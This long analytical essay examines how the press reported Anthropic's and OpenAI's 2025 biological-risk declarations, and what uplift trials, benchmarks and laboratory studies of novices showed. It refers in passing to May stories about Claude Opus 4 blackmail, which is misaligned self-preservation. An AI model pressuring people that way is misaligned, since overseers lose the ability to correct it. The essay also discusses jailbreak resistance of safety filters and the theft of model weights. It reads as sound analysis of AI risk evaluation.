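OpenAI began the drift by putting the careful definition in a footnote and a looser phrase in the main text. Axios's version is defensible, because someone can have relevant technical training without a background in biology. Fortune's summary is not defensible, because it dropped the training completely. That makes the group of possible attackers far larger and the forecast about the models more dramatic, since a model would have to be much better to guide someone with no scientific training than to help a science graduate.

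The mistake was avoidable. Jackson (2025) quoted the footnote's definition in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, an article for the news site eWeek, and BGR also quoted it.

Fortune also wrongly reported in its summary that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier". High was the lower of OpenAI's two levels, below Critical. OpenAI first designated a model Critical in September 2026, for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. RTTNews had made the same mistake about Anthropic's ASL-3 in May.

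Nolan did not repeat the phrase in the article itself, but she wrote of a "high-risk classification", which still blurs the distinction between capability and risk. OpenAI's threshold concerns a model's *capability*, meaning what it could do without safeguards. The *risk* to the public also depends on how well the safeguards work. A model can therefore be High in capability while the remaining risk is low, and OpenAI's case for releasing such models depends on this. Fortune's wording was partly excusable, because Axios had already described the threshold as "a high level of risk" and OpenAI's own footnote referred to "high-risk launches".

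Reports also repeated errors from May. Nolan again wrote that models at Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, are powerful enough to pose significant risks, and SiliconANGLE then wrote that ASL-3 "means" Claude Opus 4 is powerful enough to potentially be used in creating bioweapons. Anthropic had said it did not know whether the model needed ASL-3.

Jackson was the only one of the five June writers to raise a possible commercial interest. She found it "notable" that OpenAI had published its post a day after accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. She did not say what the connection might be, and the timing alone proves little. The post itself contained stronger grounds for scepticism, in a passage that none of the five stories quoted. OpenAI wrote that safety and security were becoming services and sectors that "will pencil out for investors", and promised to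 help speed this up.

### ChatGPT agent: from "treat as" to "can"

With ChatGPT agent, the press had a real product to report on, as well as OpenAI's first High declaration. Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) was the most detailed news story about the declaration. In the sixth paragraph, Nolan reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had said the company did not have definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

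The headline is partly defensible, because "aid" can mean very little help, and OpenAI had reported that outside testers thought the agent could reduce some practical difficulties for an attacker. But OpenAI had not warned that the agent could give the kind of help that defines High. Nolan claimed that it could in her second paragraph, where she reported the High classification and then wrote, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.

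Nolan's article presented a precaution taken under uncertainty as a test result, though each step looks like ordinary reporting. OpenAI wrote that it had decided to *treat* the launch as High. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had *classified* the product as High, then used the Preparedness Framework's definition of High to describe the product.

OpenAI's staff had already taken one of those steps on social media, where both Gu and Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the agent the first model they had "classified" as High. Gu explained that OpenAI uses the label when a model could significantly lower the barriers to misuse before any safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". That definition is compatible with the caveat, but a journalist who looked up the formal threshold would have found no such allowance for uncertainty.

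Barak was more forceful than the system card. He wrote that "the risk is very real" and that some people dismissed it because they thought models only repeated what a search engine could find. He said this might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today". He then conceded that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to create severe biological harm, but added that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

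Barak was sure that the agent offered more than a search engine, but he did not know whether the extra help would be enough for a novice to succeed. He explained that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, he thought, the agent could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice "closer to a subject matter expert". That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it does not cover laboratory skill, which the experts OpenAI consulted thought inexperienced users would still need.

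Nolan quoted Barak at length and included his hedge in her fourth paragraph, so readers who got that far would have learned that OpenAI was unsure. But she quoted only people who worked for OpenAI. She also described the agent as an attempt to "cash in" on a fashionable area of AI. She was explaining why OpenAI was selling agents, and did not suggest that the biological warning was part of the sales pitch.

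### A quotation loses its first half

The weekly AI newsletter Transformer covered the launch of ChatGPT agent in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The article opened by reporting that OpenAI said the product might "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In the system card, those words follow "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could". Transformer quoted the full sentence a few paragraphs later.

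Four days later, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) used the same shortened quotation. Semafor cited Transformer for another point and may have found the quotation there too. The article expressed some doubt with the words "could potentially", but its readers could not tell that OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence. Semafor also added its own example, "designing a virus or other biological weapons", but OpenAI's High classification covers help with *known* threats. The biosecurity and chemistry experts who tested the agent's ability to help design new ones had found no significant advantage over existing resources.

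Transformer was as concerned about accountability as about the danger, and complained that the public was relying on "the good graces of AI companies". It credited OpenAI with taking precautions and contrasted it with Elon Musk's xAI, which had released its model Grok 4 without publishing safety information. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found attacks that OpenAI then fixed, and called this the first case it knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. Semafor kept the "good graces" quotation and briefly mentioned OpenAI's precautions, but left out the comparison with xAI and the government testing.

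Transformer was also the only one of the six to report biology test scores. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Transformer added that the agent did about as well as o3 on other tests, and that experts saw substantial potential for it to help people, particularly those with laboratory experience.

But like the other five, Transformer missed what may be the most useful finding for judging novice uplift. OpenAI had asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse requests. The specialists found that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the agent's mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. They thought the real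 threat would come from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. This is more informative than "has the ability to aid" or "no definitive evidence", because it describes what might stop an attacker and who might succeed anyway.

### Product stories and stronger claims

TechCrunch's story, which BusinessGhana ran as *OpenAI launches a general purpose agent in ChatGPT*, treated the launch as product news. It first mentioned the High designation in the eleventh paragraph, after the agent's shopping abilities and mathematics scores. It then reported that OpenAI had no "direct evidence", but OpenAI's word was "definitive". Direct evidence bears on a question without a chain of inference, but it need not settle the question as definitive evidence would. OpenAI's tests used stand-ins for weapons work, so "direct" may be accurate. But readers could take it to mean that OpenAI had little evidence,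 when it had a good deal of suggestive evidence.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) changed the caveat more seriously. It reported no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe biological harm, but OpenAI's doubt was about what the model *could* do. The product had just gone on sale, so there was little question of it having already caused harm.

The same article claimed that internal testing and external audits had "confirmed" the model's ability to give step-by-step help that could simplify making biological threats. Outside virologists had found that the agent could combine background knowledge, experimental design and protocols in a single exchange. But "confirmed" overstates the evidence, because the other specialists found errors and OpenAI called its decision precautionary because it was uncertain. IBTimes UK also wrote that Barak had "told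 Fortune" something that Fortune had taken from his social media post.

*OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Agent*, from the technology site Notebookcheck, included no caveat. Its headline cited "a higher risk of financial theft and bioweapon creation", and the article advised readers worried about AI stealing their bitcoin to consider an offline wallet. Like Fortune, it quoted the definition of High as though OpenAI had shown that the agent met it.

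The table compares the five June stories with these six from July. For the June stories, "caveat" means OpenAI's statement that its assessments cannot definitively predict misuse.

| Story | What the headline claims | Caveat | Outside expert quoted | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June** | | | | |
| Axios | Riskier models are "imminent" | Missing, but has a "Reality check" | None | Lehane's remark, without comment |
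| Nolan, Fortune | Future models carry a higher bioweapons risk | Missing | None | Not raised |
| SiliconANGLE | AI could aid bioweapons development | Missing | None | Not raised |
| Jackson, eWeek | Next models may help "bad actors" | Missing | None interviewed, but cites research | Defense Department contract |
| BGR | ChatGPT "needs to know" how to make bioweapons | Missing, but says o3 is below High | None | Not raised |
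| **July** | | | | |
| Nolan, Fortune | Agent "has the ability to aid" bioweapon development | Fourth to sixth paragraphs | None | "Cash in", about agents |
| Transformer | OpenAI "hits the biorisk alarm" | In full, after a clipped quotation | Safety nonprofits, on AI companies generally | Not raised |
| Semafor | Model "raises bioterror risk" | Missing | Transformer | Not raised |
| TechCrunch, via BusinessGhana | OpenAI launches an agent | Eleventh paragraph, reworded | None | Not raised |
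| Notebookcheck | Agent has a higher risk of bioweapon creation | Missing | None | Not raised |
| IBTimes UK | Agent is "High Bio-Risk" | Fifth paragraph, altered | Unnamed "experts" | Not raised |

In May, stories focused on Anthropic's safeguards had kept the caveat, while stories about blackmail had omitted or muddled it. But in July, a focus on biology did not ensure that a story conveyed the uncertainty. TechCrunch included a version of the caveat in a story about shopping and slide decks, while Semafor left it out of an item about bioterrorism.

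None of the eleven stories included an interview with an independent specialist in biological weapons, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the danger, as readers of stories about Anthropic had in May. Specialists did have opinions. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence.

### GPT-5: the same words, other headlines

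On 7 August, OpenAI began its declaration for gpt-5-thinking with the words "Similarly to ChatGPT agent". Readers of the July system card for ChatGPT agent would have recognised both the declaration and its caveat.

Fortune and Semafor focused their GPT-5 coverage on topics other than biological risk. In Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, Goldman (2025) asked whether the model would be enough to keep OpenAI ahead in a "ruthless AI race". Goldman (2025) discussed the same contest in Fortune's newsletter, in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*, and the newsletter's other OpenAI item was a $1 deal with the government. In Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*, Albergotti (2025) opened with the rivalry between technology companies and with chief executive Sam Altman's praise for the model's coding, writing and health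 knowledge.

Other outlets covered the launch similarly. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases GPT-5, a potential barometer* (2025) presented it as a test of whether AI was still advancing quickly or had reached a plateau. Fox Business' *OpenAI GPT-5 is here* (2025) had "PhD-level experts in your pocket" in its headline. On safety, it reported general assurances from Alex Beutel, OpenAI's safety research lead, that the company had tested GPT-5 rigorously and made it robust against misuse.

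None of these five pieces mentioned biological weapons in its headline or opening. This is a rough measure of attention, since a reporter can mention a designation further down, as TechCrunch did in July. But Fortune and Semafor had both led with the same designation a few weeks earlier, so their coverage had clearly changed.

OpenAI's sales pitch and its biological warning were also about much the same ability. In July, Barak worried that an agent without safeguards could give a novice advice close to an expert's. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised to put "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Journalists repeated the promise in their headlines, while the concern about novices appeared in the system card.

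### Why did the designation attract less attention?

Repetition is a plausible explanation for the limited coverage of GPT-5's classification in August. In July, Fortune, Transformer and IBTimes UK all reported that ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI had given this classification. GPT-5 was not the first, and OpenAI itself presented the decision as a continuation of what it had done in July, so an editor could reasonably have seen no news in it.

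OpenAI's declaration for GPT-5 repeated the wording it had used for ChatGPT agent, but the new product was open to many more people. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers, whereas it made GPT-5 available to everyone who used ChatGPT, with limits on free use. A much larger audience matters if the concern is that a small fraction of users might seek dangerous help. Repetition may explain why journalists lost interest, but it doesn't show that the second declaration was less important.

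The difference in coverage isn't simply due to OpenAI briefing Axios in June and nobody in August. According to Wikipedia's article *GPT-5*, OpenAI held a press briefing on 6 August, the day before the launch, where Altman called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A briefing also doesn't seem necessary for coverage, since Nolan built much of her July story from Barak's and Gu's online posts.

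The topics company staff chose to discuss may matter more. Heidecke talked to Axios about bioweapons in June, and Barak and Gu wrote about them in quotable terms in July. The August coverage led with statements about how good GPT-5 was. A declaration in a system card gets reported only if someone points it out or a reporter reads the card closely.

GPT-5's biological risk had to compete for coverage with plenty of other news about the launch. OpenAI presented the model's scores in coding, mathematics and visual reasoning at a livestream, which AIwire (2025) reported in detail. Complaints soon followed, and DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered the misleading performance graphs and the limits on use in *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. ChatGPT agent had a smaller launch, so its biological risk had less to compete with.

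Competition from other launch news cannot be the whole explanation, though. Claude Opus 4 was also a flagship model, with its own benchmark scores and a blackmail story, and TIME and CNBC still put its safeguards in their headlines. Anthropic was activating ASL-3 for the first time, and it had published a separate announcement about ASL-3 and given TIME an interview with its chief scientist. The comparison suggests that a biological declaration can get headlines even at a busy launch if it is new and the company promotes it. GPT-5's declaration was a repeat, and OpenAI's launch publicity led with other things. Because these conditions all changed at once in August, the coverage does not show which mattered most.

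ChatGPT and biological weapons returned to the news in July 2026, so a general loss of interest in the subject is a poor explanation for the pattern of earlier coverage. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and bioweapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high-school biology student could follow. Gizmodo's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) cited OpenAI as saying that most of the requests concerned poisons, and told readers that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models.

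The Decoder began its summary by saying that OpenAI had "internally flagged" GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025. Readers could easily have taken this for a secret, but OpenAI had announced on launch day that it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High. The Journal's sources may have been describing private discussions that went beyond the system card.

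## Did specialists think the evidence justified the declarations?

Reporters covering the 2025 declarations rarely asked specialists about them, but several specialists and outside analysts examined the companies' evidence. They generally thought it fell well short of showing that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon, but that the companies were still right to add safeguards. These views are compatible because justifying a precaution takes much less evidence than establishing a danger.

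Anthropic gave specialists the most evidence to examine. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial, an experiment comparing people who have a model with people who don't.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

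The control group scored 25% on average, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported the uplift, measured as a multiple of the control group's score, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Jared Kaplan was probably referring to these results when he told TIME that Opus 4's performance was "significantly greater".

Anthropic thought that an uplift of up to 2.8 in this trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which is below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided that this was "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

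That was a reasonable judgement for such a small trial. Anthropic gave a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both the control group's average and the Opus 4 average. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have produced an uplift of about 2.9, above the threshold.

The upper line, a fivefold uplift, may have been impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out that five times that is 125%. If a perfect plan scores 100%, the highest possible uplift in this trial was fourfold. Anthropic also offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define it. Ho and Berg's best guess at the formula makes it equivalent to the fivefold line. If it instead means 80 percentage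 points more than the control group, it would require a score of 105%. Unless scores could exceed 100%, the trial could reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt, but could not have crossed the company's line for significant additional risk.

All participants made critical mistakes in their plans. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) that those with Claude made substantially fewer. So an uplift of 2.5 meant much better plans that still had serious flaws.

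### Anthropic's other tests

The other results were mixed as well. The table shows four tests that Anthropic gave to the model without a human novice.

| Type of test | Opus 4's result | Level that would concern Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 0.83 on one, 0.72 on the other | Above 0.80 (below 0.50 is reassuring) |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Above the expert average | Expert average of 22.1% |
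| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| General laboratory biology questions | Matched or beat humans on three of four sets | All four sets |

Opus 4 crossed the upper line on one of the two long tasks, which is the best evidence in the table for a real increase in danger. It also beat the expert average on the troubleshooting questions, but the older Sonnet 3.7 had too. Opus 4 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7 on weapons knowledge, although Anthropic warned that human grading made those scores unreliable.

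Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the long tasks, between the lower and upper thresholds, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, noting that it was still below the upper threshold. But the lower threshold is the one that matters for ruling out danger, and Sonnet 4 was above it on both tasks. The decision is defensible because Sonnet 4 gave much less uplift in the planning trial. Still, Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 with these scores even though it treated a result just below the lower threshold as grounds for doubt about Opus 4.

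Anthropic said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". It was also unsure how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, which became the main question for outside specialists.

### Why weak evidence could still justify safeguards

Ho and Berg published their review of eight developers on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's declaration. Neither is a biosecurity specialist, but they got feedback from several people who had helped build the virology troubleshooting test.

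Ho and Berg found that the most common tests were benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark automatically. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already matched or passed human experts on most of the public benchmarks. When that happens, a benchmark is "saturated" and is no longer much use for assessing newer models. Anthropic considered the virology test saturated too, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement even if models had outscored the experts.

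Companies described most of the remaining tests in too little detail to judge. They have a good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained all the omissions. Knowing the maximum score on Anthropic's planning trial, for example, would not help an attacker. They also noted that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, because admitting them creates extra work and restrictions, whereas other critics suspected the companies of fear-mongering. Anthropic did publish ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, compared with OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had apparently published none.

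Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but they still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They reasoned that a low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. But a model with a high score may still be unable to do so, since answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic described this uncertainty as a "zone of ambiguity" in 2026.

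Whether the evidence is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 5% chance that an unprotected model would give a determined novice real help. The specialist should reject the claim that the model is dangerous, since it is probably false, but may still want safeguards. Omitting safeguards that were needed could contribute to a pandemic, which is much worse than inconveniencing some legitimate biologists.

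The weakness of this argument is that it would support safeguards on almost any capable model for as long as the tests stay inconclusive, and it gives companies no reason to make the tests conclusive. For this reason, Ho and Berg wanted harder evaluations and more transparency, and suggested that companies could run laboratory studies at regular intervals, such as every six months.

Some researchers doubted that AI models posed much biological risk. Five months before Anthropic's declaration, Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and that the available studies did not show that existing models posed an immediate risk. A 2023 experiment with a design similar to Anthropic's supports their view. Researchers found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language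 models and plans written with only the internet.

Anthropic responded in September 2025 that models had improved substantially since then, and that its own trial now showed "clearer warning signs". That is a fair answer to anyone who relies on the 2023 result, but it doesn't address the complaint about immature methods, since Anthropic's trial had at most ten people in each group and an upper threshold that may have been impossible to reach.

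### Had the companies declared too late?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, had nearly the opposite worry. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (27 August 2025), he repeated an earlier criticism that the companies had said models such as Sonnet 4, o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities but "certainly didn't show that".

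OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of a later laboratory trial. OpenAI said the model was below its High threshold for biological capability, but did not explain what score would have changed that assessment.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a further problem with the o3 report. OpenAI had used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% on that version, which suggested no progress. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report therefore missed an improvement in the ability that people were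 worried about. OpenAI probably didn't do this deliberately, because the test's makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

Reed and colleagues compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks clearly enough that outsiders can assess them. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partially by one or more companies, including eight that were met fully. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria, even partially, for any single test of Opus 4, and Google DeepMind met at most five of 19 for any single test of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

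None of the three companies met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how they drew out the models' abilities, and no concrete statement of what result would prove their conclusions wrong. The last omission is the most serious for judging a declaration, because "we cannot rule it out" is hard to challenge when the company hasn't said what evidence would be enough to do so.

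The STREAM checklist has two limitations as a measure of the declarations. The companies published these reports before it existed, so they had not promised to follow it. It also leaves out human uplift trials and expert testing, so Reed and colleagues did not grade the planning trial that mattered so much to Anthropic's decision.

If the companies' earlier assurances were poorly supported, as Stein-Perlman argued, a model may have crossed the threshold before any company said so. The declarations are good evidence of when each company stopped offering reassurance, but weaker evidence of when the danger grew.

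### Praise for the safeguards and doubts about security

Stein-Perlman called the safeguards "load-bearing" because the companies' case for releasing the models now depended on them. A specialist can therefore accept the declaration and still question whether the safeguards are good enough.

Nikki Teran, a senior technical consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gave the most favourable assessment in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, and also liked the detailed system card, the extensive outside testing, the continuous monitoring and a July meeting with government researchers and nonprofits about biodefence. Teran thought OpenAI had a feasible way to detect attackers because they would probably need a model's help over a long period.

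Teran did not independently test the agent's abilities or its defences, so the article endorses OpenAI's approach without showing that it works. Teran called performance over the coming months "the real test" and asked how well the filters would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it could catch someone trying to misuse the system.

Stein-Perlman was less impressed overall, but his view of the filters was similar to Teran's. He thought that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published reasonable plans and decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, though not a complete argument that the models were safe. He was much more critical of Google DeepMind and xAI, which by late August had also said that their top models might have dangerous biological capabilities. DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and he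 doubted xAI's claims about its own.

He objected mainly to the companies' security, because he feared criminals might steal a model's weights and publish them. He judged the companies by RAND's five-level scale and thought current models needed the third level.

| Company | What it said about security | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals | Adequate if true, but the exception for insiders is "dubious" |
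| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above level two |
| Google DeepMind | Had reached level two | Credible but inadequate |
| xAI | Could stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state | "Very implausible" |

These are an outsider's estimates. He called his figure for OpenAI a guess, and OpenAI had published too little for any outsider to do much better. He also thought that almost all of the risk would come from more powerful future models. He saw the 2025 safeguards mainly as a sign of whether the companies were honest and on track to handle harder problems, so he cared about security gaps even if a theft that summer would have increased biological risk only "somewhat".

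### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Many of the specialists' disagreements are about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. Someone without it might get a perfect protocol from a chatbot and still ruin the experiment. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating this barrier, but agreed that written tests could not settle the matter.

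The first laboratory studies were tiny. Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2024 and saw no evidence that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggested that the tasks were too easy to show a difference and that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people assumed. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues described a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a chosen molecule, and gave some of them OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet. They saw signs that the model helped, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

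Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, then ran a far larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, so the trial was already under way when OpenAI made its two High declarations. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

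The trial measured what the models could do without safety classifiers, their main protection. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start, but GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The results are therefore more relevant to Anthropic's declaration than to OpenAI's.

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to focus on how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

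The models clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. The estimate was compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

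The partial results were more favourable to the models. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is the best guess but no benefit is also possible.

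Some of the trial's findings may explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices would have struggled to notice. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because videos can show a technique instead of only describing it. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

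Novices with models do much better at work on a computer than in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Their headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so accuracy itself rose a bit more than threefold. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored about 28%, above the 22% average for expert virologists. Yet novices using models from the same period or slightly earlier had only about a one in 20 chance of finishing the core laboratory tasks.

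### What the trial implies for the 2025 declarations

The laboratory results weaken the case for alarm. Active Site gave 77 people an equipped laboratory, the necessary materials and Opus 4 without its classifiers, and 73 still failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and ingredients and join the steps into one project. In hindsight, Anthropic's caveat looks accurate, and the news stories that said Opus 4 had proved dangerous seem to have overstated the evidence.

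The results give more support to the precaution reading, but they don't fully vindicate it. In a combined analysis of the three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of about 1.3, and probably no more than 2.35. That is below the 2.8 that Anthropic regarded as acceptable, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic applied its limit to scores for written plans, not to success in a laboratory. With these figures in May 2025, Anthropic might have found it easier to argue that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it didn't have them, and its decision has to be judged on what it knew then.

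Many specialists would have been surprised by the figures too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) what the trial would find. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The respondents thus expected models to more than double the success rate, so the companies' concern matched informed opinion at the time. However, that opinion did not accurately predict what novices could do in a laboratory.

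Average results can also obscure the people of greatest concern. The specialists whom OpenAI consulted about ChatGPT agent worried about a resourceful, persistent novice, and trials of paid volunteers working four hours a day can provide little evidence about such a person. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, which suggests that inexperience is a less reliable barrier than the low success rate implies. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak with colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on lack of experience to keep people safe.

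### Would today's models help more?

SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The reanalysis concerns a core task that began with a choice of materials and method, which a model could in principle get right without any lab work.

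In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most appeared to have failed because they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count suggested.

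The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis found that some novices failed because the models gave them bad advice. This weakens the reassuring explanation that novices failed because they lacked manual skill, which no AI could fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

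Other 2026 results support the same conclusion. In April, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded all of its human expert scores on knowledge tests. They also did well on longer tasks, but those results were less conclusive. The doubt that Ho and Berg raised about high test scores in 2025 also applies to these results.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what researchers measured in any AI safety evaluation and which claims the results support. By that standard, the Active Site trial supports a claim about novices using mid-2025 models, but not the claim that current models are safe. The reanalysis supports the claim that models now give better advice, but it does not show that novices would succeed with it. A new laboratory trial could show whether they would, but no comparable trial with 2026 models appears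 to have been published.

Developers have begun to test whether a model can do laboratory work without a novice to carry it out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, using harmless organisms. This capability is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to its High threshold, which is defined by help for novices.

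## Were the declarations marketing or a bid for regulation?

Sceptics make two accusations about the companies' motives, often without separating them. They say that warnings advertise a model's power, and that warnings frighten governments into passing rules that large companies can afford to follow but their smaller rivals cannot. Critics call the second *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

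A company could boast that its AI is dangerous without wanting any new law, and it could push for laws that hurt its own sales. The marketing and regulatory accusations therefore have to be judged separately, the first by what impresses customers and the second by whom a particular rule would burden.

Few critics described the 2025 biological declarations as marketing or a bid for regulation. The loudest critics were talking about AI warnings in general, so their remarks are weak evidence of how people understood ASL-3 or OpenAI's High designations.

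### Critics who did address biology

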